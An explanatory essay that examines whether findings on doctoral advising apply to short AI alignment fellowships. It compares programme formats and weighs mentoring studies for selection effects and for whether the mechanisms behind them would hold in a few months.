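# Does evidence from doctoral advising apply to short AI alignment fellowships?

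## What alignment fellowships are and how they differ from a doctorate

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who check them. An alignment fellowship is a paid, full-time research placement in which the fellow works under a named mentor for roughly ten weeks to six months. Most of these programmes operate in Berkeley or London. One of them, the nonprofit MATS, reports 631 alumni.

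Quantitative research on scientific mentoring mostly follows doctoral students and postdocs, called protégés in the studies, through years of work with an established academic. Someone who designs or funds a fellowship and wants to know what good mentoring does will find this research first. Whether its findings hold for a person who stays twelve weeks depends a good deal on how fellowships are set up.

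### Two fellowships

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) began in late 2021. For summer 2026 it planned its largest cohort up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. That autumn's cohort lasted 10 weeks, and the winter 2027 cohort will last 12. MATS pays the winter fellows $6,400 a month, covers their housing, meals and travel, and provides up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects.

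Applicants to the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models, take standardised tests of coding and research taste (judging which questions and experiments are worth doing). Applicants then rank the research groups ("streams") they want to join, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to match them.

Once the programme starts, a fellow can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor, plus messages in between. Some streams offer more. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory nonprofit in Berkeley, two or three hours a week is not unusual. MATS also employs research managers, a role that doctoral students rarely have anyone to fill. They meet most fellows and mentors weekly and help with planning, obstacles and coordination.

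How topics are chosen depends heavily on the stream. In one cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. In a stream on AI control (methods for keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to), the mentor proposes several projects and also listens to fellows' pitches. The "megastream", a coalition of mentors who share an application, starts with a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Its fellows get about a week to try projects before they submit preferences.

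At the end of the main phase, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply, based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's two milestones, which have usually been a research plan and a poster. MATS tells summer 2026 applicants that about 75% of all fellows continue and that extensions make up around 60% of total fellow time. These figures are consistent, since twelve weeks is about 2.8 months and, if three quarters of fellows stay six months longer, the extension adds an average of 4.5 months per fellow, or 62% of total fellow time. Twelve weeks is the minimum at MATS, and a fellow who takes the longest extension spends about 15 months there.

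The Anthropic Fellows Program has a longer core, and its published format includes no separate extension of this kind. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, began it in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people and wanted each of them to finish with a first-authored or co-first-authored paper. The current version lasts four months, and its stated goal is looser: public outputs, such as a paper. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Fellows get about $15,000 of computing a month. Applicants don't need a PhD, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers.

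Not every Anthropic fellow now works on alignment. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* also lists tracks for the January 2027 intake in machine-learning systems and performance and in reinforcement learning, a method of training models by reward. Figures for the whole programme may therefore combine safety researchers with people who never planned to work on safety.

Other programmes fall mostly within the same range of lengths. OpenAI (2026) set its Safety Fellowship at just under five months, the same length as Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* in Berkeley. In London, LASR Labs runs for 13 weeks, and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, for research on how governments and companies should govern AI, runs for three months. Pivotal, also in London, ran for nine weeks in summer 2026, and Tobias H has announced that Pivotal's cohort starting in January 2027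 will run for at least 15 weeks. These formats change almost yearly, which makes it awkward to pool several cohorts into one study.

Newer "residencies" fall outside the definition. The Anthropic Residency takes professors, founders and senior engineers for six weeks to six months. *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes a MATS residency that lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. MATS, which also runs twelve-week fellowships, says the residency is for problems that need years rather than weeks. One of its tracks, Anchor, is a two-year staff post for people who want neither a PhD nor a postdoc.

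### Beside a doctorate

In the United States, the median person who finished a research doctorate in 2024 took 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 7.3 years from the start of graduate school. These figures are from *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency that surveys people as they finish their doctorates.

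| | US doctorate | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Median 5.7 years | 10–12 weeks, then 6–12 more months for about three in four fellows | 4 months |
| Who supervises | A professor, with a committee that examines the thesis | One or more mentors, many from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes, plus a research manager | Anthropic researchers |
| Who picks the topic | Student and professor together, often over a year or more; the professor's grants may settle it | Depends on the stream, from a set direction to the fellow's own pitch | Mentors pitch, fellows choose and shape |
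| What comes out | A thesis, usually with journal or conference papers | A research plan and a poster; papers often need the extension | Public output, such as a paper |
| Where people go next | In computing, mostly industry, then postdocs and university jobs | The extension, then safety work in companies, nonprofits, government or start-ups | Jobs at Anthropic or other organisations |

Fellows get far less total supervision than doctoral students, even with the same weekly hours. An hour a week for twelve weeks comes to twelve hours. A doctoral student who met a supervisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, would get about 250 hours over the median 5.7 years. Messages, group meetings and extensions narrow the gap but don't close it.

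Fellows also have less time than doctoral students to choose a problem. GovAI gives its fellows two weeks to explore before they settle on a proposal. LASR Labs gives one week to compare projects, then matches people into teams of three or four, though it says that learning to tell promising projects apart often takes many years. A doctoral student who picks a bad topic has time to find out and pick another, but a fellow mostly does not, so the result depends more on which projects the mentor offers.

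Fellowships and doctorates differ in the kind of output they produce as well as the number. GovAI accepts a journal article, a report, an op-ed or a blog post. OpenAI would accept a benchmark or a dataset. Fellows in the MATS megastream often need further funding and mentoring after the main phase to finish their projects, which then usually become papers with the fellow as first or co-first author. A study that counted papers on the last day of such a programme would miss most of them.

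Alignment fellowships aim at jobs outside universities, but so do most computing doctorates by now. The two differ less in this respect than people tend to suggest. Of the people who earned a US computing doctorate in 2024 and reported their plans, 56.5% had a definite job and 19.6% a definite postdoc, according to NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*. Of those jobs, 63.0% were in industry and 30.3% at universities. The Computing Research Association (CRA) also found in its 2025 survey that industry was the top destination for new computing PhDs. Much of the literature on mentoring, however, treats an academic career as the normal outcome.

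Doctoral students in one department start with roughly similar backgrounds, while past participants at LASR Labs range from current undergraduates to engineers with a decade at Google and people who already hold PhDs in physics or chemistry. For a fellow with a physics PhD, the fellowship is a change of subject rather than a small substitute for doctoral training. An average over the whole group could hide a large benefit for some fellows and almost none for others.

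### What a programme did, and what it picked

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 applicants and rejects 100 others. Two years later, 70 of the fellows and 40 of the rejected applicants work in alignment. That difference would not by itself show that the fellowship put 30 more people into the field.

But the fellowship chose those 100 because they looked promising. Suppose 55 of them would have got into alignment even if the programme had been cancelled. This outcome for the same people without the programme is called the counterfactual. The treatment effect, the difference the programme made, is then 70 minus 55, or 15 people. The other 15 of the 30 (55 minus 40) are a selection effect, which comes from who was admitted rather than from what the programme did.

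Researchers can't observe how fellows would have done without the programme, so they have to estimate it from a comparison group, and the estimate is only as good as that group. If the programme chose fellows by lottery, the applicants who lost the draw would be a fair comparison. MATS instead tests applicants on research taste and then lets mentors rank them, so a fellow who shows good taste at the end may have had it on arrival. The extension selects again, partly on the mentor's endorsement, so if extension fellows later do better than those who left after twelve weeks, some of the gap was there before the extra months began.

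Studies of doctoral advising have a similar problem. Strong students seek out well-known professors, who can be selective, so a student's later success reflects both that sorting and whatever the professor taught.

### Four questions for a doctoral finding

Suppose, though, that a doctoral study has dealt with selection and found a real treatment effect. It still describes doctorates. The word for a finding that holds in a second setting because the mechanism behind it also works there is transfer, and four questions help to judge it:

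1. What outcome did the study measure?
2. Through what mechanism did mentoring produce it?
3. Do the conditions for that mechanism hold in a fellowship?
4. Is there evidence from a shorter programme?

The middle two come from policy evaluation, where researchers have argued for years over when a trial in one country should guide a government in another. In "The Generalizability Puzzle" (2017), Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster warned against asking only whether a result "replicates". They break a programme into the steps by which it is supposed to work and check each step against local facts. Their best-known case is a Kenyan programme that told schoolgirls how much more likely older men were than teenage boys to have HIV. Girls who heard this had fewer pregnancies with older men. The Kenyan trial was sound, but a survey in Rwanda found that girls there already greatly overestimated how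 common HIV was among men. Accurate figures would not have raised their estimate of the risk, as they had in Kenya, and might have made older men seem safer.

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, and Jeremy Hardie argue in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) that a cause seldom works alone. It needs what they call support factors, and a trial can succeed without anyone noticing which ones were present. In a randomised trial in Tennessee, pupils in smaller classes learned more, partly because the schools had good teachers and spare rooms. When California cut class sizes across the state, it had to hire many underqualified teachers and take over rooms meant for other uses, and it got much less for its money.

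Time is the support factor to worry about most in a fellowship, because some mechanisms need more of it than others. A mentor can introduce a fellow to an employer in one email. But if protégés benefit by watching several of their own projects fail and learning to see failure coming, twelve weeks may be too short for even one project to run its course and fail. The doctoral study might report the same average benefit in both cases, so that average is of little use for predicting a fellowship's effect until someone has worked out which mechanism produced it.

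Some doctoral studies measure success by how many doctoral students a scientist goes on to train. Few fellows will ever train any, so a finding based on that measure could be true and still have no bearing on whether a fellow becomes a good safety researcher at a company.

Reasoning about mechanisms is easy to get wrong, so it helps to check it against evidence from shorter programmes. Bates and Glennerster similarly ask how strong the evidence is that people in general respond in the way the theory requires. Undergraduate summer research placements are an obvious source, since many last about as long as the main phase at MATS, though their students are younger and the goal is often graduate school. If a mechanism looks plausible but no shorter programme has tested it, a fellowship should treat the doctoral finding as a guess to test on its own fellows.

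## What the doctoral studies measured and what their results depend on

Strong students and well-known professors choose each other, so a plain comparison of protégés will nearly always favour eminent mentors. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to get round this in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, published in PNAS. They used doctoral theses and online academic family trees to link mentors to protégés, and followed 37,157 people in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017.

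### Students of future prizewinners

Ma and colleagues looked for a difference between mentors that students could not have seen when choosing them. They argue that, before the prize, scientists who win a major prize late in their careers already have a rare skill in producing celebrated research, but look on paper like several colleagues who will never win. If mentors who look alike attract similar students, a later gap between those students should come from the mentoring.

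This kind of design is called matching, and here it went as follows:

1. For each mentor who later won a prize, they recorded 11 things a student might have gone by: field, gender, year of first paper, university rank, research topics, papers, citations, journal quality, coauthors, students and h-index (the largest number h for which the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each).
2. They looked for mentors who never won a prize and were statistically similar on all 11. For anything that changes over a career, such as citations, they compared the mentors year by year up to the prize.
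3. They kept only those students of the prizewinners who had graduated before the prize. A stricter sample kept only those who had graduated at least ten years before it.
4. They compared how often the two sets of students won prizes themselves, entered the US National Academy of Sciences, or became "superstars", meaning people who had done both and were in the top quarter of their field for citations.
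5. They ran a regression within the matched groups to adjust for other measured differences, such as how many students each mentor had.

The abstract reports a two- to fourfold rise in the chance of these outcomes. The detailed results are more spread out:

| Outcome for the protégé | Raw ratio | Ratio after adjustment | 95% interval after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
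| Enters the academy | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Becomes a superstar | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The adjusted ratios are odds ratios, which are close to ratios of probabilities when outcomes are rare. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper. Only the adjusted estimate for prizes is as high as the low end of the range in the abstract. For the academy and superstardom, the data are compatible with almost no effect.

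The adjustment may also remove part of mentoring's effect. The regression holds constant the protégé's own citations and number of coauthors, which both build up after training, and good mentoring may have earned the protégé those citations. So 1.4 could be too low for the academy, and 4.4 is probably too high.

Ma and colleagues think the mentors passed on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people pick up by working beside someone. Their study did not measure this knowledge. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Uzzi gave the examples of how a mentor comes up with research questions, brainstorms and deals with collaborators.

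Sponsorship, meaning help through references, introductions and the mentor's name rather than teaching, explains one of the regression results at least as well. Having a mentor who was a member of the academy multiplied a protégé's odds of entering it by 2.1, compared with 1.4 for having a mentor who later won the prize. Members elect new members, so a mentor who belongs to the academy can support a former student's candidacy decades later. Leaving out students who graduated after the prize does not rule out sponsorship, because a mentor can go on helping earlier students after winning it.

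### A doubling without any teaching

Sorting alone can produce results of this size. Suppose 1,000 strong and 1,000 ordinary doctoral students work with mentors who teach them nothing. A strong student has a 10% chance of winning a prize one day and an ordinary student a 2% chance, whoever supervises them. Half the students work with eminent mentors and half with less known ones. The eminent mentors choose first, so 750 of their 1,000 students are strong, compared with 250 of the other 1,000.

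The eminent mentors' students win 80 prizes, 75 by strong students and 5 by ordinary ones. The other mentors' students win 40 prizes, 25 by strong students and 15 by ordinary ones. Having an eminent mentor appears to double a student's chance of a prize, even though it has no effect.

Suppose researchers match the mentors on citations, papers and university rank. This removes any sorting based on those measures, and among the matched mentors the split narrows to 600 strong students against 400. The totals become 68 prizes and 52, a ratio of 1.3. The real effect of mentoring is still zero, and the ratio comes from the sorting that remains. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around 1.3.

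Someone who knew which students were strong could compare the strong students in each group and would find 10% in both. Matching can only account for recorded characteristics, and Ma and colleagues matched the mentors, not the students.

Ma and colleagues checked afterwards whether the two groups of students were alike. The groups took first jobs at universities of similar rank, went on to advise similar numbers of students and, in a sample with Mensa scores, had similar IQs. But first jobs and student numbers come after training, so they reflect both what the students brought and what the mentors added. Ma and colleagues had expected well-matched students to have similar early publication records, but the records differed. For about ten years after graduation, the students of mentors who never won a prize were ahead, with 37 citations a year against 28. Ma and colleagues think this makes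 their estimate cautious, since early leads normally grow. The gap also suggests that similar mentors had different kinds of students or trained them differently from the start.

Students may also have noticed differences between advisors that the 11 attributes don't cover. *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners* (Tian et al., 2025) compared prizewinners with equally influential scientists who had not won. The prizewinners more often combined existing ideas in new ways, worked across more disciplines and were exposed to new topics more often through their collaborators. A perceptive student who visited the labs of a future prizewinner and a comparable scientist might notice some of these differences long before the prize was awarded.

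Roberta Sinatra, who studies social systems at the IT University of Copenhagen, praised the study's controls in Chemistry World but pointed out that it leaves out protégés who never published or who quit early. If prizewinning mentors neglect weak students and more of those students drop out, the remaining ones will look better than the full intake would have.

Even if the whole effect were real, a fellowship has little of what the study relied on. The protégés had years with their mentors. The study measured lifetime honours in old disciplines, and its matching needed mentors with long citation records, which many alignment mentors don't have. The most awkward difference is timing. The students of future prizewinners pulled ahead only about ten years after graduation, so an evaluator who compared the two groups at year five would have picked the wrong mentors. MATS has existed only since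 late 2021.

Other work also suggests that early output is a poor guide to later output. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, studied 239,931 pairs of mentors and protégés in the biosciences. Protégés who worked closely with the mentor in a large group published more in highly cited journals during training and less afterwards. They also used matching, which can't establish causation, and they present the pattern as an association.

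### Success as the number of people one trains

Three more studies measure a protégé's success by how many researchers they go on to train. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, called this fecundity and found that among mathematicians it correlates with other measures of academic success. The choice of measure can change the result. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of students trained by protégés of future prizewinners and the number trained by other protégés.

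*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) uses 18,856 "triplets" from a crowdsourced family tree of academics, mostly in neuroscience. Each triplet is a trainee, a doctoral mentor and a postdoctoral mentor. The study has no matched comparison group. It uses a two-part regression, with one part for the odds that a trainee gets a permanent research post (judged by whether they ever train anyone) and the other for how many people they train per decade if they do. About 60% of trainees never trained anyone. The final model uses only 2,109 triplets, because most of the others lacked publication data or dates, or included trainees who had finished training too recently.

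A trainee's odds of a permanent post were 8.9% higher for each extra person per decade that the postdoctoral mentor trained, or about 53% higher for five extra people per decade. The doctoral mentor's training record mattered less. Liénard and colleagues also compared the wording of abstracts to measure how similar trainees' and mentors' work was. Trainees did better when their two mentors worked on different things and their own papers stayed close to the postdoctoral mentor's. Liénard and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of combining two bodies of expertise that few others have together.

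But trainees choose a postdoc after their doctorate, when they already have a record, so prolific labs may simply recruit people who were already doing well. Liénard and colleagues tested two related explanations for the gain, a move to a more prolific mentor than the last one and a move into a busier subfield, and neither explained it. Neither test can detect whether prolific labs recruit stronger people. The only variable they tried that gave any indication of ability was the number of papers written with each mentor.

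The study found that the length of a postdoc did not predict success. But the average postdoc in the data lasted between about three and four years, so the result has no bearing on a twelve-week fellowship. The result also depends on a career path in which a second long apprenticeship leads to a permanent academic post, and fellows have no such path. Synthesis carries over more easily, because a fellow with a physics PhD who joins a machine-learning project has two kinds of expertise to combine, though only months to do it.

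Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, asked whether having several doctoral supervisors is better than having one. They counted the doctoral students later supervised by 95,502 scientists who earned doctorates between 1945 and 2000, mainly in mathematics with some in physics and chemistry. They compared scientists with more and fewer recorded supervisors, adjusting for decade, type of university and how many students the supervisors had. Each extra supervisor was associated with about 27% lower odds of never supervising a doctoral student and, among scientists in a position to supervise any, an expected number of students about 29% higher.

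Able students may attract extra supervisors. Wuestman and colleagues acknowledge this but think the bias is small, because they adjust for the supervisors' own success. However, that adjustment does not measure the students' ability.

Gaps in the database could also produce part of the result. About a tenth of these scientists have two or more supervisors on record, so if everyone else had one, the average would be about 1.10. The actual average is 1.054, so roughly one scientist in twenty has no recorded supervisor. Volunteers supply the entries, and someone whose supervisor is missing may well have missing students too, which would by itself make extra supervisors look useful.

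The Liénard and Wuestman findings on mentors with different expertise partly conflict. Wuestman and colleagues measured the difference by the distance between two supervisors in the academic family tree. Going from the closest possible pair to an unconnected one raised the expected number of students by 7%, but also raised the odds of having none by about 13%. They call this a "high-risk, high-gain" strategy. Liénard and colleagues also tried family-tree distance but dropped it because it predicted nothing, so they find a benefit only when they compare the texts of papers. Pairing fellowship mentors from different fields may therefore lead to more failed projects.

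Both studies give a zero to a scientist who leaves for industry and trains nobody, and most successful fellows would also get a zero. The supervisors in Wuestman's study also shared responsibility for a thesis that took years, which is a different job from that of a research manager who meets a fellow every week. Some evidence suggests that different mentoring jobs help in different ways. *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success* (Setiono, Ho and Lambert, 2026) surveyed scientists who held career-development awards from the US National Institutes of Health about their mentoring. Research mentors were linked to publications and grants, while help with careers and morale came more from coaches, connectors and sponsors. The scientists had already won a competitive award, and they reported the benefits themselves.

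### Studies that come closer to removing selection

Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, studied about 8,000 graduates of elite economics programmes at eight US universities. Students of prolific advisors published more, as usual. They then tested whether a university's graduates did better on average when it employed more prolific advisors. Sorting within a university can't affect this comparison, because moving the best students from one advisor to another doesn't change the university's average. The evidence for an effect became much weaker, and was strongest for the advisors' own research output. Angrist and Diederichs conclude that successful advisors mostly attract students who were already likely to succeed. However, university averages could hide a real benefit to a few students.

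They also cite a 2010 study by Fabian Waldinger that points the other way. Waldinger used Nazi Germany's expulsion of Jewish and politically unwelcome mathematicians as a natural experiment and found that doctoral students did worse in the departments that lost professors. The students had not chosen the loss, so it is hard to attribute the result to sorting.

Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, found a smaller disruption of the same kind in a leading Japanese physics programme. Students there join a professor's lab for a two-year master's degree and usually stay for a doctorate. When the professor retires, moves or dies, the students carry on under someone else. Kikuchi and Nakajima measured how much each student's publication record grew from the master's to the doctorate, which cancels out any fixed difference in ability. Growth varied more among groups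 that changed professor than among groups that didn't, as expected if professors vary in how well they advise.

From that extra variation they estimated that an advisor one standard deviation better adds at least 0.54 standard deviations to a student's growth, or about 0.64 more first-authored papers in top journals. The result held when they used only moves and deaths, which students could hardly have foreseen. This is the best evidence of the group that advising itself has a causal effect. It comes from one department and from years of daily work in a lab, and it measures how much advisors differ without identifying what the good ones do.

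*Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, a paper on mentoring for undergraduate women, cites a broader meta-analysis that found a much more modest average association. Its 166 studies compared students who had mentors with students who didn't. The correlation between having a mentor and academic success was 0.19, which accounts for under 4% of the differences in students' success. This doesn't contradict the result from Ma and colleagues, who compared one kind of mentor with another on very rare outcomes. But these results give little support to a fellowship that expects to double its fellows' chances of ordinary success.

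How mentors rank also depends on which outcome is measured. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026) found in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* that early-career advisors led on some measures and senior advisors on others.

### Claims to test on a fellowship

Each row of the table turns a doctoral finding into a statement that could be true or false of a fellowship.

| Study | What it found | The claim for a fellowship | Main doubt |
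|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Students of future prizewinners win more prizes | A few months beside a mentor with good research taste lead a fellow to choose better problems | Nobody measured the skill, and students may have arrived with it |
| Ma and colleagues | Students of academy members enter the academy more often | A mentor's references and introductions get a fellow a job that an equally skilled person would miss | The same pattern would appear if members taught better or chose better students |
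| Liénard and colleagues | Trainees of two dissimilar mentors stay in research more often | A fellow who combines an earlier field with the mentor's does useful work that neither field would have produced alone | With a different measure, dissimilar supervisors also went with more failures |
| Liénard and colleagues | The postdoctoral mentor matters more than the doctoral one | The last placement before a job affects where a fellow goes more than earlier training does | Prolific labs may recruit people who were already ahead |
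| Wuestman and colleagues | Students with more supervisors train more people | A second advisor gives a fellow knowledge or help that the mentor does not | Able students may attract more supervisors, and the records have gaps |
| Kikuchi and Nakajima | Advisors differ widely in how much their students improve | Fellows with equal skill at the start improve by different amounts under different mentors | One department, with years of contact |
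| Angrist and Diederichs | Universities with more prolific advisors show little clear gain | Well-known mentors have successful fellows mainly because they pick them well | An average over a university can hide gains for a few students |

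## Whether research skill and judgement can be taught in months

Ma and colleagues think prizewinners pass on tacit knowledge to their students, who had years to absorb it. Nobody has measured how long that takes, but researchers have tested whether much shorter training improves research skill at all. The most careful test found no evidence that it does.

### Boot camps for doctoral students

Many US doctoral programmes in the life sciences send new students to a boot camp of two days to two weeks, or to a "bridge" programme of four to eight weeks. These teach experimental design, statistics, programming or scientific writing, and students tend to rate them highly. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) tested whether students who attended became better researchers than those who didn't.

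Feldon and colleagues followed 294 students at 53 US institutions who began doctorates in autumn 2014. Of these, 48 had attended a boot camp or bridge programme just before or just after their first year. Each student submitted a research proposal or report, written alone, before the doctorate began and again at the end of the first and second years. Two biologists with PhDs scored every piece without knowing whose it was, giving 0 to 3 points for each of several skills, such as framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls and analysing data. The scorers agreed closely (between 0.78 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Feldon and colleagues also surveyed the students every year about their confidence, their advisors and their sense of belonging, and checked the publications the students reported.

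Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons between students who had attended the programmes and students who had not, and no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of 115 tests should come out significant by chance if the programmes had no effect. Before the correction, they found two significant differences with one set of adjustments and four with another, all favouring the students who had not attended. Data analysis was the skill the programmes taught most often, to 26 of the 48 attendees, and attendees were no better at it than the other students.

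But with only 48 students against 246, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it is at least about 0.44 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to the 67th percentile. After the correction for 115 tests, a benefit confined to one skill would need to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. That would lift the average student to the 76th percentile, which few courses of any length do.

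Word made a related objection in *When Do Workshops Work?*, on behalf of the Carpentries, an organisation that teaches researchers coding and data skills in two-day workshops. Some of the programmes may have concentrated on statistics and others on writing or on helping students settle in, and averaging them together could hide a success in each. Suppose, for example, that the data-analysis teaching raised the scores of those 26 students by half a standard deviation and the other 22 attendees gained nothing. The average gain over all 48 would be 0.27 standard deviations, and a single test would fail to detect it about six times in ten, even before any correction.

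This objection supports the possibility of narrow benefits but not broad ones. If the programmes had made students better researchers in general, many of the 115 comparisons should have favoured the attendees, and some should have been statistically significant.

Word's other main objection, which matters more for fellowships, is that the students who skipped the boot camps were also in full-time research training, and their doctorates may have taught them the same material within two years. So the study measured what a short course adds to a doctorate. Many fellows would otherwise have been writing commercial software or working in a physics lab, where nobody would have taught them how to run an alignment experiment. The study also left out 23 students who quit their doctorates, so it would have missed the benefit of a programme that mainly stopped people from quitting.

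The Carpentries' own evidence is weaker than Feldon's. In a follow-up survey of 530 past learners, 77% said they were more confident with the tools from their workshop, and the share using such tools daily had risen by 14.5 percentage points. People can probably report accurately how often they write code, but the survey had no comparison group, and those who had given up coding were presumably less inclined to answer.

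Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues (2023), in *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training*, brought together 30 experts, some from large training programmes, including the Carpentries. They call Feldon's study the most extensive independent one of its kind, though they don't conclude that all short training fails. They also point out that some learners benefit from even bad teaching. A fellowship that admits people on tests of coding and judgement selects for such learners. Its fellows may improve quickly under a mediocre mentor, and many would have improved quickly somewhere else.

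A boot camp of two days to two weeks takes 16 to 80 hours. A fellowship of ten to sixteen weeks at 40 hours a week takes 400 to 640 hours, and the fellow spends them on a real project rather than on lessons. Feldon's result therefore can't settle what effect a fellowship has, but it is a reason not to judge one by how much the fellows enjoyed it.

### Spreading the same hours out

Feldon and colleagues expected short training to have no effect, because people usually learn more when practice is spread over a long period ("spaced") than when it is packed into a short one ("massed"). They cite an experiment by Budé and colleagues in which first-year students took a statistics course with the same materials and activities over either six months or eight weeks. The six-month group understood the concepts better during the course and just after it. Word accepts this point and defends short courses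 mainly for cases where a longer one isn't available.

Learners often judge packed teaching to be more effective than spread-out teaching even when their test results show the opposite, which could explain why boot camps get such good reviews.

How much this counts against a fellowship depends on the skill. A fellow who runs experiments every working day for twelve weeks gets about 60 days of practice with a night's sleep between them, so practice in experimental work is already fairly well spaced. But the fellow typically chooses a project only once, in the first week or two. An extension of 6 to 12 months adds both hours and spacing, so either could explain a fellow's improvement during it.

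A fellowship could separate them by spreading the same 480 hours over 24 weeks at half time. That creates problems the statistics course didn't have. Research projects lose momentum when they are interrupted, and a half-time fellow needs a second income. The spacing evidence mostly concerns how well people understand and remember material, and it may not apply to how well they see a project to completion.

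### One year against two

*How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact...* (Vu, Arruda and colleagues, 2026) compares a two-year and a one-year research training programme at California State University, Long Beach. The longer programme covered students' third and fourth years, and the shorter covered only their fourth. Both paid students to do research with a faculty mentor alongside their degrees and gave them similar group teaching. The study covers 117 trainees, 53 on the longer programme and 64 on the shorter.

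| Outcome | One year | Two years | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated research skills at the end | 0.28 points lower on a six-point scale, after adjustment | | Yes |
| Published at least once | 9.7% | 26.1% | Yes |
| Enrolled in a doctorate | 35.9% | 26.4% | No |
| Enrolled in a master's degree | 37.5% | 34.0% | No |
| Sees self as a researcher | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | No |

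The publication gap is what one would expect if papers mostly take time. Vu and colleagues counted publications over both years, including the year before the one-year trainees joined. The gap also rests on small numbers, 12 people against 6, and the raw difference would no longer be significant if two of the 12 had not published.

The lack of a difference in doctoral enrolment is weak evidence that the programmes were equal. With groups this small, the data are compatible with the one-year programme sending anywhere from 7 percentage points fewer to 26 points more of its trainees on to doctorates than the longer one. The university also didn't assign students at random. It chose the one-year trainees partly because they had already done some research, which may be why they felt as much like researchers as the others did. And the longer programme gave more total training as well as more time,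 so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Comparing fellows with and without an extension would have the same problem.

In earlier work reviewed by Vu and colleagues, students in a two-year programme rated their own writing steadily higher over time, but their ratings of their data analysis and statistics peaked after the first summer, fell by the end of the first year and then rose again. Vu and colleagues suggest that the students may have overestimated their early gains. A fellowship that surveys its fellows in week twelve may therefore record their self-ratings at a similar early peak.

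Another study in their review used scored research proposals instead of self-ratings. First-year graduate students who had done more semesters of undergraduate research scored higher. Keener students probably do more semesters of research, so some of this pattern is selection, but it also fits with skill building up over more than one summer.

### Two days that changed careers

The strongest evidence for brief mentoring comes from a two-day workshop for women who were assistant professors of economics, which a committee of the American Economic Association ran every other year from 2004 to 2014. Groups of four or five participants and one or two senior women in their area spent about an hour on each participant's draft paper or grant proposal. Panels covered publishing, grants and how tenure decisions work. The workshops had more applicants than places, so the organisers chose participants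 by lottery within each research area.

Blau, Currie and colleagues (2010) reported early results in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* The 2004 participants had gained about 0.5 more publications than the control group after one year, 1.5 more after three years and 2.4 more after five, measured from each woman's own starting point. In the 2006 lottery, every applicant from a top-ten department landed in the workshop group by chance. The 2004 group had no such imbalance, so its results are more convincing.

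*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 women from all six workshops up to 2018. By then, 28 women who had lost the draw had reapplied and attended a later workshop, so the estimates are based on the original lottery rather than on who eventually attended. The workshop raised the chance of having a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points. It also raised the chance of having tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments by 9.3 percentage points; 12.6% of the sample had reached that.

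The workshop did not raise the chance of tenure overall. Participants were 12 percentage points less likely to have tenure at an unranked institution, which roughly cancels their gains at higher-ranked ones. So the workshop seems to have moved some women economists to better departments.

This is a large effect for two days, and it probably didn't come from better research skill. The women were about three years past their doctorates and already publishing. Controlling for publications and grants removes about a third of the gain in top-50 tenure, and Ginther and colleagues think that role models, contacts and inside information may explain some of the rest. Many participants stayed in touch for years. A fellow who arrives with a physics PhD might benefit in the same way from a mentor who reads one draft closely and introduces them to five people. An undergraduate who has never finished a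 research project has less skill and experience for an adviser to build on.

The trial also shows how late such benefits appear. Anyone who had judged the workshop after a year would have found almost nothing.

More contact doesn't automatically bring more benefit. Okuyemi, Weber-Main and colleagues (2026), in *Grant writing coaching groups*, randomised groups totalling 367 early-career biomedical researchers who were writing grant applications. Everyone got eight group coaching sessions over five months, and half the groups could also call on a coach for up to ten hours over the next 18 months. Among faculty, 41% of those with the extra access won a grant, against 29% of those without it, but the gap was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the groups.

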